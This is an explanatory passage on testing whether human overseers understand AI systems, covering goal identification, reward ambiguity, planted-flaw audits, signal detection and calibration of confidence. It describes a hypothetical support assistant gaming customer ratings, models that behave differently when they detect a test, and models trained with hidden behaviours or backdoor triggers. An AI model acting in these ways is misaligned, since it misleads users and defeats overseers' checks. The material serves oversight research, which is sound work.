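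At one decision point in Anderson and colleagues' game, an enemy tank threatened a friendly city, and 77% of students wrongly predicted what the agent would do. Many expected it to destroy the tank to protect the city. But the agent got no reward for damaging tanks, and it ignored them unless a tank was the only enemy left. A student who thought the agent was defending its side could still have predicted many of its other attacks correctly.

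Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after new evidence, shows how much one well-chosen case can reveal. In terms of odds,

$$\frac{P(\text{ratings} \mid \text{reply})}{P(\text{problems} \mid \text{reply})} = \frac{P(\text{ratings})}{P(\text{problems})} \times \frac{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{ratings})}{P(\text{reply} \mid \text{problems})}.$$

Suppose an overseer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant works toward ratings, or odds of 1 to 9. In the chat about the bad wiring, an assistant that works toward ratings would restart the line 90% of the time. One that works toward solved problems would do so 10% of the time, because it misdiagnosed the fault. If the assistant restarts the line, the last fraction is $0.9/0.1 = 9$, and the odds become even. A second, unrelated case of the same strength would raise the probability that the assistant works toward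 ratings to 90%.

An ordinary password chat has a fraction of 1, so it favours neither goal. It takes about 45 chats that slightly favour the same goal, each with a fraction of 1.05, to provide as much evidence as the chat about the wiring.

The tester doesn't know in advance how the assistant will reply, but can still estimate which chats are worth trying. Uncertainty about two goals, when one has probability $p$, is

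$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

The tester's uncertainty is 1 bit when the two goals are equally likely and 0 when the tester is certain. The information gain of a case is the uncertainty before seeing the reply minus the average uncertainty afterwards. The examples in the table are invented and start from equal probabilities. The second and third columns give the chance of the reply under each goal.

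| Chat and possible reply | Ratings | Solved problems | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten password: sends a reset link | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Vague complaint: asks for details | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Credit slightly outside the policy: grants it | 90% | 60% | 0.09 |
| Bad wiring: restarts the line | 90% | 10% | 0.53 |

A case can be hard to predict but uninformative, like the vague complaint. A tester who picks difficult chats may find many that everyone gets wrong and learn nothing about which goal any of them has in mind.

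Sanneman and Shah use information gain to choose which pairs of trajectories to show people. Their tester already knows the reward function and wants to know what the person believes about it. The calculation is the same, except that the hypotheses are the person's possible beliefs and the evidence is the person's answers.

However, the calculation covers only the goals that someone has thought to include. If the assistant has instead learned to avoid giving bad news, it might also restart the line, and the tester would become more confident that it works toward ratings. Testers can guard against this by including some cases where neither goal predicts the assistant's behaviour well, and by asking overseers to describe the objective before showing them a list.

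### Different rewards can produce the same behaviour

An overseer can't tell some reward functions apart, whatever cases they see. In *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) found that many different reward functions usually fit the same optimal behaviour. An extreme example is a reward of zero for everything, which fits whatever the agent does because it makes every behaviour equally good. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that the problem remains even with perfect information about the optimal behaviour.

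Doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best, for example. A less obvious change is potential shaping, which Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, include in a catalogue of such changes. It gives each situation $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, with zero for the end of the task, and changes the reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ by action $a$:

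$$R_2(s, a, s') = R_1(s, a, s') + \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The discount $\gamma$, which is slightly below 1, makes later rewards count for less. What an action adds by reaching a situation, the next action takes away by leaving it. Over a whole task that starts in situation $s_0$, everything cancels except the first term:

$$\text{total under } R_2 = \text{total under } R_1 - \Phi(s_0).$$

Every course of action from the same starting point loses the same amount, so the best one stays the best. For example, a company could give the support assistant a point for diagnosing a fault and take the point back when the chat ends. Apart from the small effect of the discount, this rule would give the assistant no new reason to diagnose anything. Someone who read only the first half of the rule might say that the assistant's objective was to diagnose faults.

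This limits what a tester can fairly mark as wrong. If an overseer describes $R_2$ and the answer key contains $R_1$, the overseer would lose marks for naming the wrong features despite predicting the best behaviour perfectly. Skalse and colleagues point out that this ambiguity is harmless when all the candidate reward functions lead to the same result for the purpose at hand. For example, an overseer who decides on refunds only needs to describe the objective correctly where it affects refunds.

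But some differences between reward functions are harmless only in a particular environment, such as the mazes that had only red doors. In another environment, the same functions may favour different behaviour. Observing an agent in several tasks can therefore rule out reward functions that a single task would leave open.

### Goals that separate only in new situations

An agent's goal is particularly hard to identify when nothing in training separated it from the alternatives. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* with CoinRun, a platform game. They rewarded an agent for reaching a coin, which was always at the far end of the level during training. When they put the coin elsewhere, the agent often ran past it to the end.

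An overseer who watched the training could have believed that the agent was pursuing the coin and predicted every run correctly. This overseer would have scored perfectly on any number of test cases from training.

The usual goal-identification test treats the reward function as the agent's goal, so it would also have marked the wrong answer as correct. An overseer who correctly said "it runs to the end of the level" would have been marked wrong. Towers and colleagues reduced this risk by choosing goals that should look different in ordinary play. A tester who can't do that should first run the agent in situations where the likely goals would lead to different behavior, and then base the answer key on what it does.

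For the support assistant, one such situation would be a chat channel where customers can't leave ratings. If the assistant books more repairs there than on channels with ratings, that is some evidence that it pursues ratings on those channels. The test is less informative if the assistant has learned to give pleasing replies whether or not a rating follows, because it would then behave the same on both kinds of channel.

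Artificial test cases also have a weakness in that models can sometimes tell a test from real use, as Bengio and colleagues warn, so a made-up chat about bad wiring might get a more careful reply than a real customer's chat would. It is safer to draw separating cases from real traffic where possible, even if someone has to read a hundred chats to find five.

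## Can the overseer find a flaw planted on purpose?

The internet company's developers could give the engineer a planted-flaw test by training a copy of the support assistant to grant a credit whenever a customer mentions a rival company, whatever the refund policy says. The engineer can send this copy any messages they like, then has to say whether anything is wrong with it and, if so, what.

The answer key is more reliable than in a goal-identification test, because the tester can check that the flaw is there. The overseer also has to look for the flaw without a list of possible answers, which is closer to the real job. But the test covers only the kinds of flaw that someone thought to plant.

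### Setting up a fair test

1. Plant one flaw in a model and confirm that it changes the model's behaviour.
2. Mix the flawed models with clean ones.
3. Don't tell reviewers which models have flaws, how many do or what the flaws are.
4. Before anyone starts, write down what will count as finding the flaw.

The first step matters because training doesn't always produce the intended defect. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on irrelevant cues, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. They checked each classifier by adding the cue to images that lacked it and counting how often the answer switched to the one associated with the cue. They called a model faulty if this happened more than 85% of the time and clean if it happened less than 10%.

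If every model in the test has a flaw, a reviewer who calls everything faulty gets a perfect score. Too many flaws in one place can also make a reviewer suspicious, since someone who has already found five will keep looking. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of AI systems that review scientific papers, addresses both problems. It uses one clean copy and three flawed copies of each paper, with four of the 12 planted errors in each flawed copy.

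The scoring rule has to settle borderline answers before the test, because a tester who decides after reading an answer may be influenced by how they want the test to turn out. Suppose the engineer reports that the assistant is too generous with credits. This is true but leaves out the rival company, so someone relying on the report to fix the problem might tighten the refund policy and leave the flaw in place.

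### Hits, false alarms and d-prime

Suppose a reviewer examines 60 copies of the assistant and flags 16 of the 20 flawed ones and 12 of the 40 clean ones. Then

$$\text{hit rate} = \frac{16}{20} = 0.80, \qquad \text{false-alarm rate} = \frac{12}{40} = 0.30.$$

The hit rate means little by itself because the reviewer can raise it just by flagging more copies. Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell flawed systems from clean ones from the readiness to raise an alarm. It assumes that each system strikes the reviewer as more or less suspicious, and that the reviewer flags every system above some threshold. Suspicion follows a bell curve for clean systems and another of the same width, but centred higher, for flawed ones. The distance between the two centres, in standard deviations, is called d-prime:

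$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false-alarm rate}) = 0.842 - (-0.524) \approx 1.37.$$

The function $z$ turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 0.5 becomes 0. A reviewer who can't tell flawed systems from clean ones has a d-prime of 0, however many they flag. With only 60 systems, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from about 0.6 to 2.1.

A d-prime of 1.37 may sound respectable, but how useful the alarms are depends on how common flaws are. If a share $\pi$ of systems are flawed, $H$ is the hit rate and $F$ is the false-alarm rate, then

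$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{\pi H}{\pi H + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Suppose 1% of systems are flawed. Out of 1,000 systems, the reviewer would flag 8 of the 10 flawed ones and 297 of the 990 clean ones, so only 8 of the 305 flagged systems, or 2.6%, would be flawed. In the test, a third of the systems were flawed, and so were 16 of the 28 that the reviewer flagged, or 57%.

The table compares this reviewer with two others, again assuming that 1% of systems are flawed.

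| Reviewer | d-prime | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested | 1.37 | 80% | 30% | 2.6% |
| Same ability, stricter threshold | 1.37 | 17% | 1% | 15% |
| Greater ability | 3.17 | 80% | 1% | 45% |

Telling reviewers to be more careful about raising alarms only moves them from the first row to the second, where they miss five out of six flaws. Reviewers may also pay less attention when flaws are rare, which is one reason airports insert fake weapons into baggage scans.

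A tester can remove the threshold from the test by showing reviewers two models, one flawed and one clean, and asking which they prefer, so that a suspicious reviewer can't reject both. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) describes such a design, with two models that perform about equally well on ordinary validation data. Under the same assumptions as before, a reviewer with a d-prime of 1.37 would choose the clean model about 83% of the time. But the product manager usually has to approve or reject a single new version, with no clean model to compare it to, so the choice of threshold still matters.

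### Noticing a flaw without being able to name it

An overseer who senses that something is wrong can delay a release, but has to know what is wrong to fix it. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models*, Correll, Havens and Nourani (2026) used a crude flaw to test whether people sense a problem and whether they can identify it. Their model predicted whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, the US licensing test for lawyers. It predicted that every Black man would fail and that everyone else would pass. Because most candidates pass, it was still right 93.7% of the time, slightly less often than a model that predicted a pass for everyone.

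Eighty-three people each reviewed eight candidates along with the model's predictions. One group of 28 saw only the candidate's profile, the prediction and a note about where the model came from, and 12 of them mentioned a problem with race or gender. Nobody in any group correctly described the rule, and only three came close, for example by naming race and family income.

Additional information made people trust the model more and notice its flaw less often. One group also saw accuracy figures, charts of the candidate's scores and profiles of similar candidates, all of which were accurate but didn't reveal the rule. This group agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other groups, and fewer of them noticed a problem with race or gender than in the group that saw the least.

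Twelve people raised a concern, a hit rate of 43%, but the false-alarm rate is unknown because the experiment had no fair model for comparison. Some people might worry about race and gender in any such system. If 40% would have raised the same concern about a fair model, d-prime is close to zero. If only 5% would have, it is about 1.5. The participants' failure to name the rule is more informative, because hardly anyone would describe this rule by chance.

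Asking people to identify the flaw can help interpret a test that has too few cases without one. In *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) had 125 students check AI-written solutions to school mathematics problems. Each student saw ten solutions, nine of which contained a planted error, and had to identify the wrong step in any they rejected. Some students saw ordinary text, while others saw one of three interactive formats, including a diagram of the steps.

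| | Judged the solution correctly (%) | Found the wrong step (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 73.5 | 66.1 |
| Diagram | 85.6 | 85.2 |

A student who rejected all ten solutions would have judged 90% of them correctly, which is better than either group managed. The overall score mixes hits and false alarms:

$$\text{accuracy} = 0.9H + 0.1(1-F).$$

The hit rate must therefore lie between 71% and 82% for the text group and between 84% and 95% for the diagram group, depending on the false-alarm rate. So students caught more errors with the diagram, but they might just have been more willing to reject solutions. The figures for finding the wrong step make this unlikely to be the whole explanation, because being more suspicious doesn't help students identify which step is wrong.

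These students could redo the arithmetic themselves. Someone overseeing the support assistant can recalculate a bill, but has no similar way to check whether the assistant is optimizing for ratings.

### Faulty models that give good answers

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, had 54 people act as quality testers for a company that sells image classifiers. They saw pictures of dogs, each with the model's predicted breed and a heatmap of what had influenced the prediction, then rated how likely they were to recommend the model for sale, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). One model had no planted flaw. The others had been trained on wrong labels, had lost part of their training, were tested on breeds absent from their training data, or relied on the background instead of the dog.

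People rejected the model that had learned from wrong labels, with median ratings of 1 or 2 depending on the type of heatmap. They also rejected the one that had lost part of its training and the one facing unfamiliar breeds. But they did this mostly because the breed names were wrong, and made little use of the heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues point out that this might not happen in a task where people can't judge the answers.

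The model that relied on the background is closest to the support assistant's problem, because a model can give the right answer from the wrong evidence. The heatmaps showed this reliance, and most people said the highlighted area was not what they had expected. But they were unsure what to do about the flaw. The median ratings were 2, 2 and 3, and some people still recommended the model.

The 2022 study tested whether knowing what to look for helps. Two hundred people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale. One group learned in advance that a model might rely on particular irrelevant cues, and the other didn't. The table shows the median ratings.

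| What people saw | Clean model, not warned | Clean model, warned | Faulty model, not warned | Faulty model, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Heatmaps | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or concept scores rated the faulty model one point below the clean one. This is some evidence that the explanations helped, but the faulty model still got a 3, the middle of the scale, and no group clearly rejected it. With a warning, only people who saw concept scores rejected it. These scores measure how strongly a chosen feature, such as a striped pattern, affects the model's answer, so someone has to think of the feature before they can test it.

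The warning also had a drawback. People who saw only predictions rated the clean model lower when warned, but they did not rate the faulty model lower. This may be partly chance, because medians on a five-point scale are coarse, but it is what we would expect if the warning made people more suspicious without helping them tell the models apart.

Heatmaps can cause false alarms too. Adebayo and colleagues measured how closely heatmaps matched an ideal one that highlighted only an irrelevant tag. On their scale, unrelated images score close to 0 and identical ones score 1. For the dog images, the type of heatmap used in the human study scored 0.76 when the model relied on the tag and 0.73 when a clean model that ignored the tag processed images containing it. A reviewer who looks for a highlighted tag would therefore suspect both models.

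*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It argues that some explanations may reveal irrelevant cues that nobody knew about in advance, and it proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds of explanation do this. Like SimEvals, the score doesn't show whether a reviewer would notice and use the information.

### Finding the trigger

Some flaws appear only when the input contains a particular trigger, so ordinary testing is unlikely to reveal them. In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) mislabeled a small number of training images to plant 12 such flaws in a network that sorts images into 1,000 categories.

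- Four triggers were small patches. A smiley-face patch made the network see a bullfrog.
- Four were visual styles, such as a jaguar pattern over the whole image.
- Four were ordinary objects. A fork in the picture made the network more likely to see a cicada.

The network's accuracy on ordinary images fell by only 2.9 percentage points, so its overall score gave little warning.

The researchers then used nine tools that generate or select images to show what pushes the network toward a given answer. A different group of 100 people saw the results from each tool, and another 100 saw the results from all nine. For each trigger, participants chose from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

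No single tool helped people choose correctly more than half the time. The best reached 49%, according to *The SaTML '24 CNN Interpretability Competition* (2024), which set out to improve on it. Some of those correct answers were presumably guesses. If a share $k$ of answers came from people who recognized the trigger and the rest were random guesses, then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{8} = 0.49, \qquad k \approx 0.42.$$

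People did slightly better with all nine tools together, but the difference could be due to chance. No tool worked for the visual styles.

Even these results came from a test that favored the reviewers. Every question had a trigger to find, so there was no chance of a false alarm on a clean network, and the correct answer was always on the list. Casper and colleagues add that planted triggers tend to be unusually strong associations, so real flaws may be much harder to find. The later competition was harder in one respect, because entrants also tried to name four secret triggers (a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant). One entry set a new record on the original 12 triggers, so the 49% reflects the tools available at the time rather than a fixed limit on what people can find.

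### An audit by a language model

*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (Liu and Yang, 2026) reports the most carefully blinded of these tests. The auditor was the language model GPT-6 Astra, with no human reviewer, so the results don't measure human understanding.

Liu and Yang trained eight models to predict how stroke patients would fare, then made three flawed copies of each. One copy underestimated the risk for one group of patients. Another reversed the usual effect of a known risk factor. In the third, the predicted risk jumped at an arbitrary age, blood pressure or delay before treatment. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, and could only submit invented patients and read the predictions.

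An early version of the set-up would have unblinded the auditor, because the error message after a failed calculation would have revealed the code that added the flaw. The researchers fixed this before the first audit. They later checked every calculation from these audits and found no attempt to look inside the models.

They also fixed the scoring rules in advance, and a program applied them. To get credit for a patient group, for instance, the auditor had to describe one that overlapped sufficiently with the planted group:

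$$\frac{\text{patients in both groups}}{\text{patients in either group}} \geq 0.5.$$

It also had to report a large enough error in the right direction, so saying only that the model was unreliable for older patients would not have counted.

The auditor, GPT-6 Astra, found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 audits, or 96%. The three audits of each model always agreed, so the effective sample is 24 flawed models, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 80% to 99%. The auditor missed one flaw, the smallest of the reversed risk factors, in all three audits. A simple program written by the researchers found all 24 flaws, but they had designed it around the three kinds of flaw and given it a list of known risk factors. GPT-6 Astra had no such list, though its instructions described the three kinds of flaw. The test therefore doesn't show how well it would find kinds of flaw that its instructions don't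 describe.

False alarms were a bigger problem. The auditor listed at least one problem in 21 of its 24 audits of clean models, so an overseer who rejected every model with a reported problem would reject nearly all of them. Of the 1,089 reports that the program could check, 60% failed the test that Liu and Yang had set in advance. The test was a poor fit because it checked only for large effects on the model's average behaviour. When they examined the failed reports more closely, most described something real but small or limited to certain patients. About 15% of all the checkable reports described something they couldn't find in the model.

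Because the rule was fixed in advance, readers can see that the 60% came from the original plan and the more favourable breakdown came later, though that doesn't make the rule a good one.

The order of the reported problems was more useful than their number. When the auditor found the planted flaw, it listed that flaw first in 68 of 69 cases. But in 11 of 24 audits of clean models, the researchers couldn't find the first problem listed. An overseer who read only the top item would see nearly every planted flaw that the auditor found, but would still need to test each claim before acting on it. This is fairly easy when the overseer can query the model, and a program can do much of the checking.

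### Estimating how many flaws are left

Software testers have long used planted flaws to estimate how many real ones remain, a method called error seeding. Suppose the developers plant 20 flaws in the support assistant. Reviewers find 16 of these, along with 12 real flaws that nobody planted. They found 80% of the planted flaws, so if they also found 80% of the real ones, then

$$\text{real flaws in total} = 12 \times \frac{20}{16} = 15.$$

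The estimate that three real flaws remain in the assistant is valid only if planted and real flaws are equally easy to find. If reviewers are half as likely to find a real flaw as a planted one, the 12 real flaws they found would be only 40% of the total, not 80%. The total would then be 30, with 18 still in the assistant.

An overseer who can find planted flaws may still miss real ones. *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study of students working with AI-written code, includes both natural and injected bugs. The injected bugs were typically small, local changes that looked like plausible slips. Real flaws can also be omissions, which are hard to spot because nothing on the page is wrong. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026), Litvak planted 100 errors in psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer found 71, and all of them together found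 93. All seven that they missed were places where Litvak had deleted information.

The company could test the assumption by restoring 20 real flaws that it had fixed in earlier versions of the assistant, mixing them with 20 invented ones and comparing how many of each the reviewers find. *Tricky²* (2026) provides material for a similar comparison in programming by adding AI-written bugs to programs that already contain human ones. Restored flaws are probably easier to find than the flaws that remain, because somebody has already found them once.

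Another approach needs no planted flaws. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 real flaws, another finds 10, and 8 appear on both lists. The second reviewer found two thirds of the first one's flaws, so if they found two thirds of all flaws, the total is again

$$\frac{12 \times 10}{8} = 15.$$

This estimate requires the two reviewers to find flaws independently. In practice, both will tend to find the obvious ones, which increases the overlap between their lists and makes the estimate too low. If both overlook omissions, as Litvak's AI reviewers sometimes did, comparing their lists won't reveal them.

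Seeding also doesn't show how many of a reviewer's alarms are real, so *To Err Is Human* (2025) uses two methods to evaluate an AI checker of scientific papers. The researchers planted 90 mistakes to estimate the share the checker catches. Separately, people examined 316 possible mistakes it had reported in published papers to see how many were real. The internet company could do the same with its reviewers, and checking their alarms would also show whether some of the supposedly clean copies had flaws of their own.

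How a flaw was trained into a model also affects how easy it is to find. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, and had an AI investigator look for them. They taught the same behaviours to some models with documents that described them and to others with conversations that demonstrated them. The behaviours were easier to find in the models trained on documents. The most successful tool raised the investigator's success rate above 80% on those models but helped much less on the ones trained on conversations.

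If the support assistant works toward ratings, it learned to do so from rewards over many chats, not from documents or demonstrations. An engineer who can find a flaw that developers taught with a few thousand documents may miss this one. Similarly, the interpretability tools that Karvonen and colleagues tested had exposed planted behaviours but didn't help predict ordinary ones. For a more realistic test, the tester could train one copy of the assistant on star ratings and another on whether the fault stayed fixed, confirm that they treat the customer with bad wiring differently, and see whether the engineer can tell which is which.

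## Does feeling sure mean understanding?

The easiest way to find out whether the engineer understands the support assistant is to ask. A questionnaire needs no flawed copies or answer key, and the company could send it to every overseer at once. But earlier studies give reasons to doubt the answers. The students in Hase and Bansal's study didn't predict noticeably better with the explanations they rated highly. Those in Hong and Roth's study became much more confident while barely improving, and people in the Ms. Pac-Man study felt sure of many wrong answers.

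### What people can report about themselves

In *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, Kölmel, Becker and colleagues asked 64 students who had spent half an hour exploring a simple classifier for three kinds of self-report. The students said how confident they were in one answer, about which features drove the classifier's output. They also said how far they agreed that they understood how the algorithm worked, and how satisfied they were with the explanations, using a scale adapted from Hoffman and colleagues.

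Confidence in a single answer is the easiest to check, because the answer is either right or wrong. An overall sense of understanding is harder to check because people mean different things by it. A support agent may mean knowing when the assistant offers refunds, while an engineer may mean knowing what it optimizes. Satisfaction with an explanation is an opinion, so there is no right answer to check it against, but it is still useful because it can show whether overseers are likely to read the explanation.

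These reports can also conflict. Each student used one of three interfaces, in which the settings for generating explanations stayed fixed, changed at random or were controlled by the student. The table shows the averages.

| | Fixed | Random | Student's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test of understanding (out of 10) | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.4 |
| Felt understanding (1–7) | 4.3 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Confidence in one answer (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.0 |
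| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.6 | 4.8 | 4.9 |
| Mental demand | 10.1 | 12.4 | 14.6 |

Only felt understanding and mental demand differed significantly between interfaces. Students may have taken hard work as a sign that they hadn't understood, although they scored about the same with each interface. With about 21 students per interface, the study could have missed a moderate difference in test scores, but the scores provide no evidence that the large difference in felt understanding reflected a difference in actual understanding.

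People may also like an explanation because it leaves things out. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (2023), people understood the stated information well but the unstated information poorly in the explanations they found easiest. For the support assistant, the unstated information could well include its objective.

### Scoring a stated probability

People are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The Brier score tests this by comparing each stated probability with what happened:

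$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2.$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the person assigns to prediction $i$ being right, and $o_i$ is 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better, and 0 is perfect.

Suppose a support agent predicts the assistant's decision in ten refund chats, says "90% sure" each time, and gets six right. Then

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{6(0.9-1)^2 + 4(0.9-0)^2}{10} = \frac{0.06 + 3.24}{10} = 0.33.$$

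These statements of confidence scored worse than saying "50%" every time, which would have scored 0.25 whatever happened. Almost all of the penalty comes from the four wrong predictions, which added 0.81 each before averaging, compared with 0.01 for each right one.

An agent can score badly by being too confident on average or by failing to tell good predictions from bad ones. Discrimination measures how well an agent tells them apart, using the same score that Karvonen and colleagues used for their AI predictors. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction was given a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The table compares four agents who each got six of ten predictions right.

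| Stated confidence | Average confidence | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all ten | 90% | 0.50 | 0.330 |
| 60% on all ten | 60% | 0.50 | 0.240 |
| 75% on four (three right), 50% on six (three right) | 60% | 0.63 | 0.225 |
| 100% on the six right, 80% on the four wrong | 92% | 1.00 | 0.256 |

The agent who says 60% every time is perfectly calibrated, but those statements don't help anyone decide which predictions to double-check. The agent who says 100% or 80% is the most overconfident of the four but probably the most useful, because getting a second opinion on anything below 100% would catch every mistake. This agent still gets a worse Brier score than the one who always says 60%, because the score combines calibration and discrimination in one number. A tester who wants to know when overseers will ask for help should therefore report discrimination separately.

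### Long answers and confident wording

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured both abilities in people reading a language model's answers. In its experiments, 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answer and explanation, and estimated the probability that each answer was right. The researchers chose questions on which the models' confidence ranged from low to high, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right.

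People generally overestimated the models' accuracy. Their discrimination, meaning their ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones, was about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. The models' internal probabilities for their own answers did much better, at 0.75 to 0.78. So those probabilities contained information about which answers were doubtful, but readers didn't get it from the models' ordinary explanations.

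In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and how sure the model claimed to be. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest versions had a median of about nine words and gave only the answer and how sure the model was. People were more confident in answers with longer explanations but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (discrimination was 0.54 with the long versions and 0.57 with the briefest). If the support assistant wrote three paragraphs to justify restarting a line, the agent reading them would probably feel surer about the decision without being a better judge of it.

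People were less confident when the model wrote "I am not sure" than when it wrote "I am sure". When Steyvers and colleagues kept only the responses whose wording matched the model's internal probability, both calibration and discrimination improved. This was a simulation, since no participant dealt with a model whose wording consistently matched that probability.

Although matching the wording improved participants' confidence, it didn't make their own answers more accurate in the multiple-choice experiments. Most of them knew little about the subjects. When they rejected the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. Knowing that an answer is doubtful is more useful to an overseer who can pass the case to someone better informed.

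### Judging one's own work with AI

An overseer who uses AI to check replies also has to judge the result they reach together. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024), in *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, had 246 people solve 20 logic problems from the US law school admission test with help from ChatGPT, and required them to send it at least one message per problem.

People using ChatGPT got 13.0 of 20 problems right on average, compared with 9.5 for people in an earlier study who worked without AI. But they thought they had got 16.5 right. Before starting they had expected 16.0, so working through them all didn't make their estimates more realistic. They also thought ChatGPT alone would have solved about 17.7, when it actually averaged 13.7. Perhaps they were partly rating ChatGPT's reputation instead of their own work.

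Average confidence was 82 out of 100 on right answers and 77 on wrong ones. Discrimination, which measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, was 0.62. For 36 of the 246 people, confidence didn't help identify which answers were right. People who claimed more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores slightly more and were no better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Fernandes and colleagues report the same pattern in a second study of 452 people, who could earn money for accurate self-assessment, so lack of effort is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

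People can also be wrong about how much they rely on AI. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), participants said they would use AI for 33% of a set of tasks, but the actual rate was 47%. On the easy versions, the figures were 20% and 38%. A company that asks its overseers how often they let an AI do their checking may therefore get an underestimate.

People aren't always overconfident, though. In *Designing Against Deskilling*, Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026) had people practise fractions, most of them with an AI assistant, and then take a test without it. On average, they underestimated how well they had done. This may be because of the task or because they had to work alone, but either way, a company can't correct for overconfidence by subtracting a fixed amount from everyone's confidence.

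### The illusion of explanatory depth

Most people think they know how a zip works until they try to explain it. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth in 2002. *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (Chromik, Eiband and colleagues, 2021) describes how laypeople in those experiments rated their understanding of devices and natural phenomena, then lowered their ratings after trying to explain the devices and phenomena or answering questions about them. The illusion is weaker for facts, such as the names of capitals, and for procedures, such as baking.

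One reason for the illusion is that people who can name a system's parts assume they know how the parts work together. Another is that an explanation has no obvious end point, so people can't easily tell when theirs is incomplete. Both could affect someone overseeing the support assistant. The overseer knows about the ratings, the credits and the restarted lines, and may mistake this for knowing what the assistant is optimizing.

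Chromik and colleagues tested whether explanations of an AI system produce the same illusion. Their model predicted the risk that a borrower would fail to repay a loan, and SHAP scores showed how much each fact about the borrower had raised or lowered the prediction. Forty people took part by video call with a moderator, and 107 took part online alone. They rated their understanding from 1 to 7 at several points. A 1 meant they could name the facts the model used, a 4 meant they knew which facts mattered more, and a 7 meant they knew how much each value mattered and how the facts interacted.

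| Average rating after | With moderator | Alone |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing predictions only | – | 4.33 |
| Exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| Writing 50–100 words on how the model works | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| Answering eight questions about its predictions | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| Seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The explanations made people feel they understood more. But on the eight questions, people with a moderator averaged 2.85 correct answers and people working alone averaged 2.66. Guessing would give about 1.9.

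Writing an explanation significantly lowered ratings only in the group with a moderator. That group spent 11 minutes writing, compared with seven for the other group, and had explored the explanations for more than twice as long. Chromik and colleagues think that having to explain helps only if people are willing to make the effort. The two groups also came from different places, so the moderator may not be the only reason for the difference.

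People working alone lowered their ratings only when they saw their results. Their earlier ratings were therefore too high, but the drop is weaker evidence of the classic illusion, because anyone might lower a self-rating after a bad test score. Just answering the questions didn't lower ratings in either group. An overseer can apparently do badly on a test and, without seeing the score, still feel as knowledgeable as before.

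Getting an explanation from a chatbot may strengthen the illusion. Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, measures the illusion as the gap between how well people say they can explain something and how they later rate their explanation. *Overconfidence without Understanding* reports an experiment with 102 students that used this kind of measure. Some students asked a custom version of ChatGPT for explanations, some received the same texts directly, and a control group received nothing. The ChatGPT group had the largest gap, and their explanations were less accurate than those of the students who received the texts directly. The questions weren't about the chatbot's own behaviour, but the result is a reason to be cautious about letting overseers learn about the support assistant by chatting with it.

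### When felt and measured understanding agree

The best evidence in favour of self-report comes from *Actionable Recourse for Automated Decisions* (VanNostrand, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), a study of 252 people. Participants saw loan applications that a model had rejected, with an explanation of what would have led to approval. One type of explanation gave exact values, such as an income of $854, and the other gave ranges, such as an income of $412 to $1,013. The ranges guaranteed approval for any application that fell within all of them.

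| | Exact values | Ranges |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly (out of 12) | 5.5 | 9.2 |
| Felt understanding (out of 25) | 13.5 | 18.3 |
| Confidence (out of 4) | 1.3 | 2.2 |

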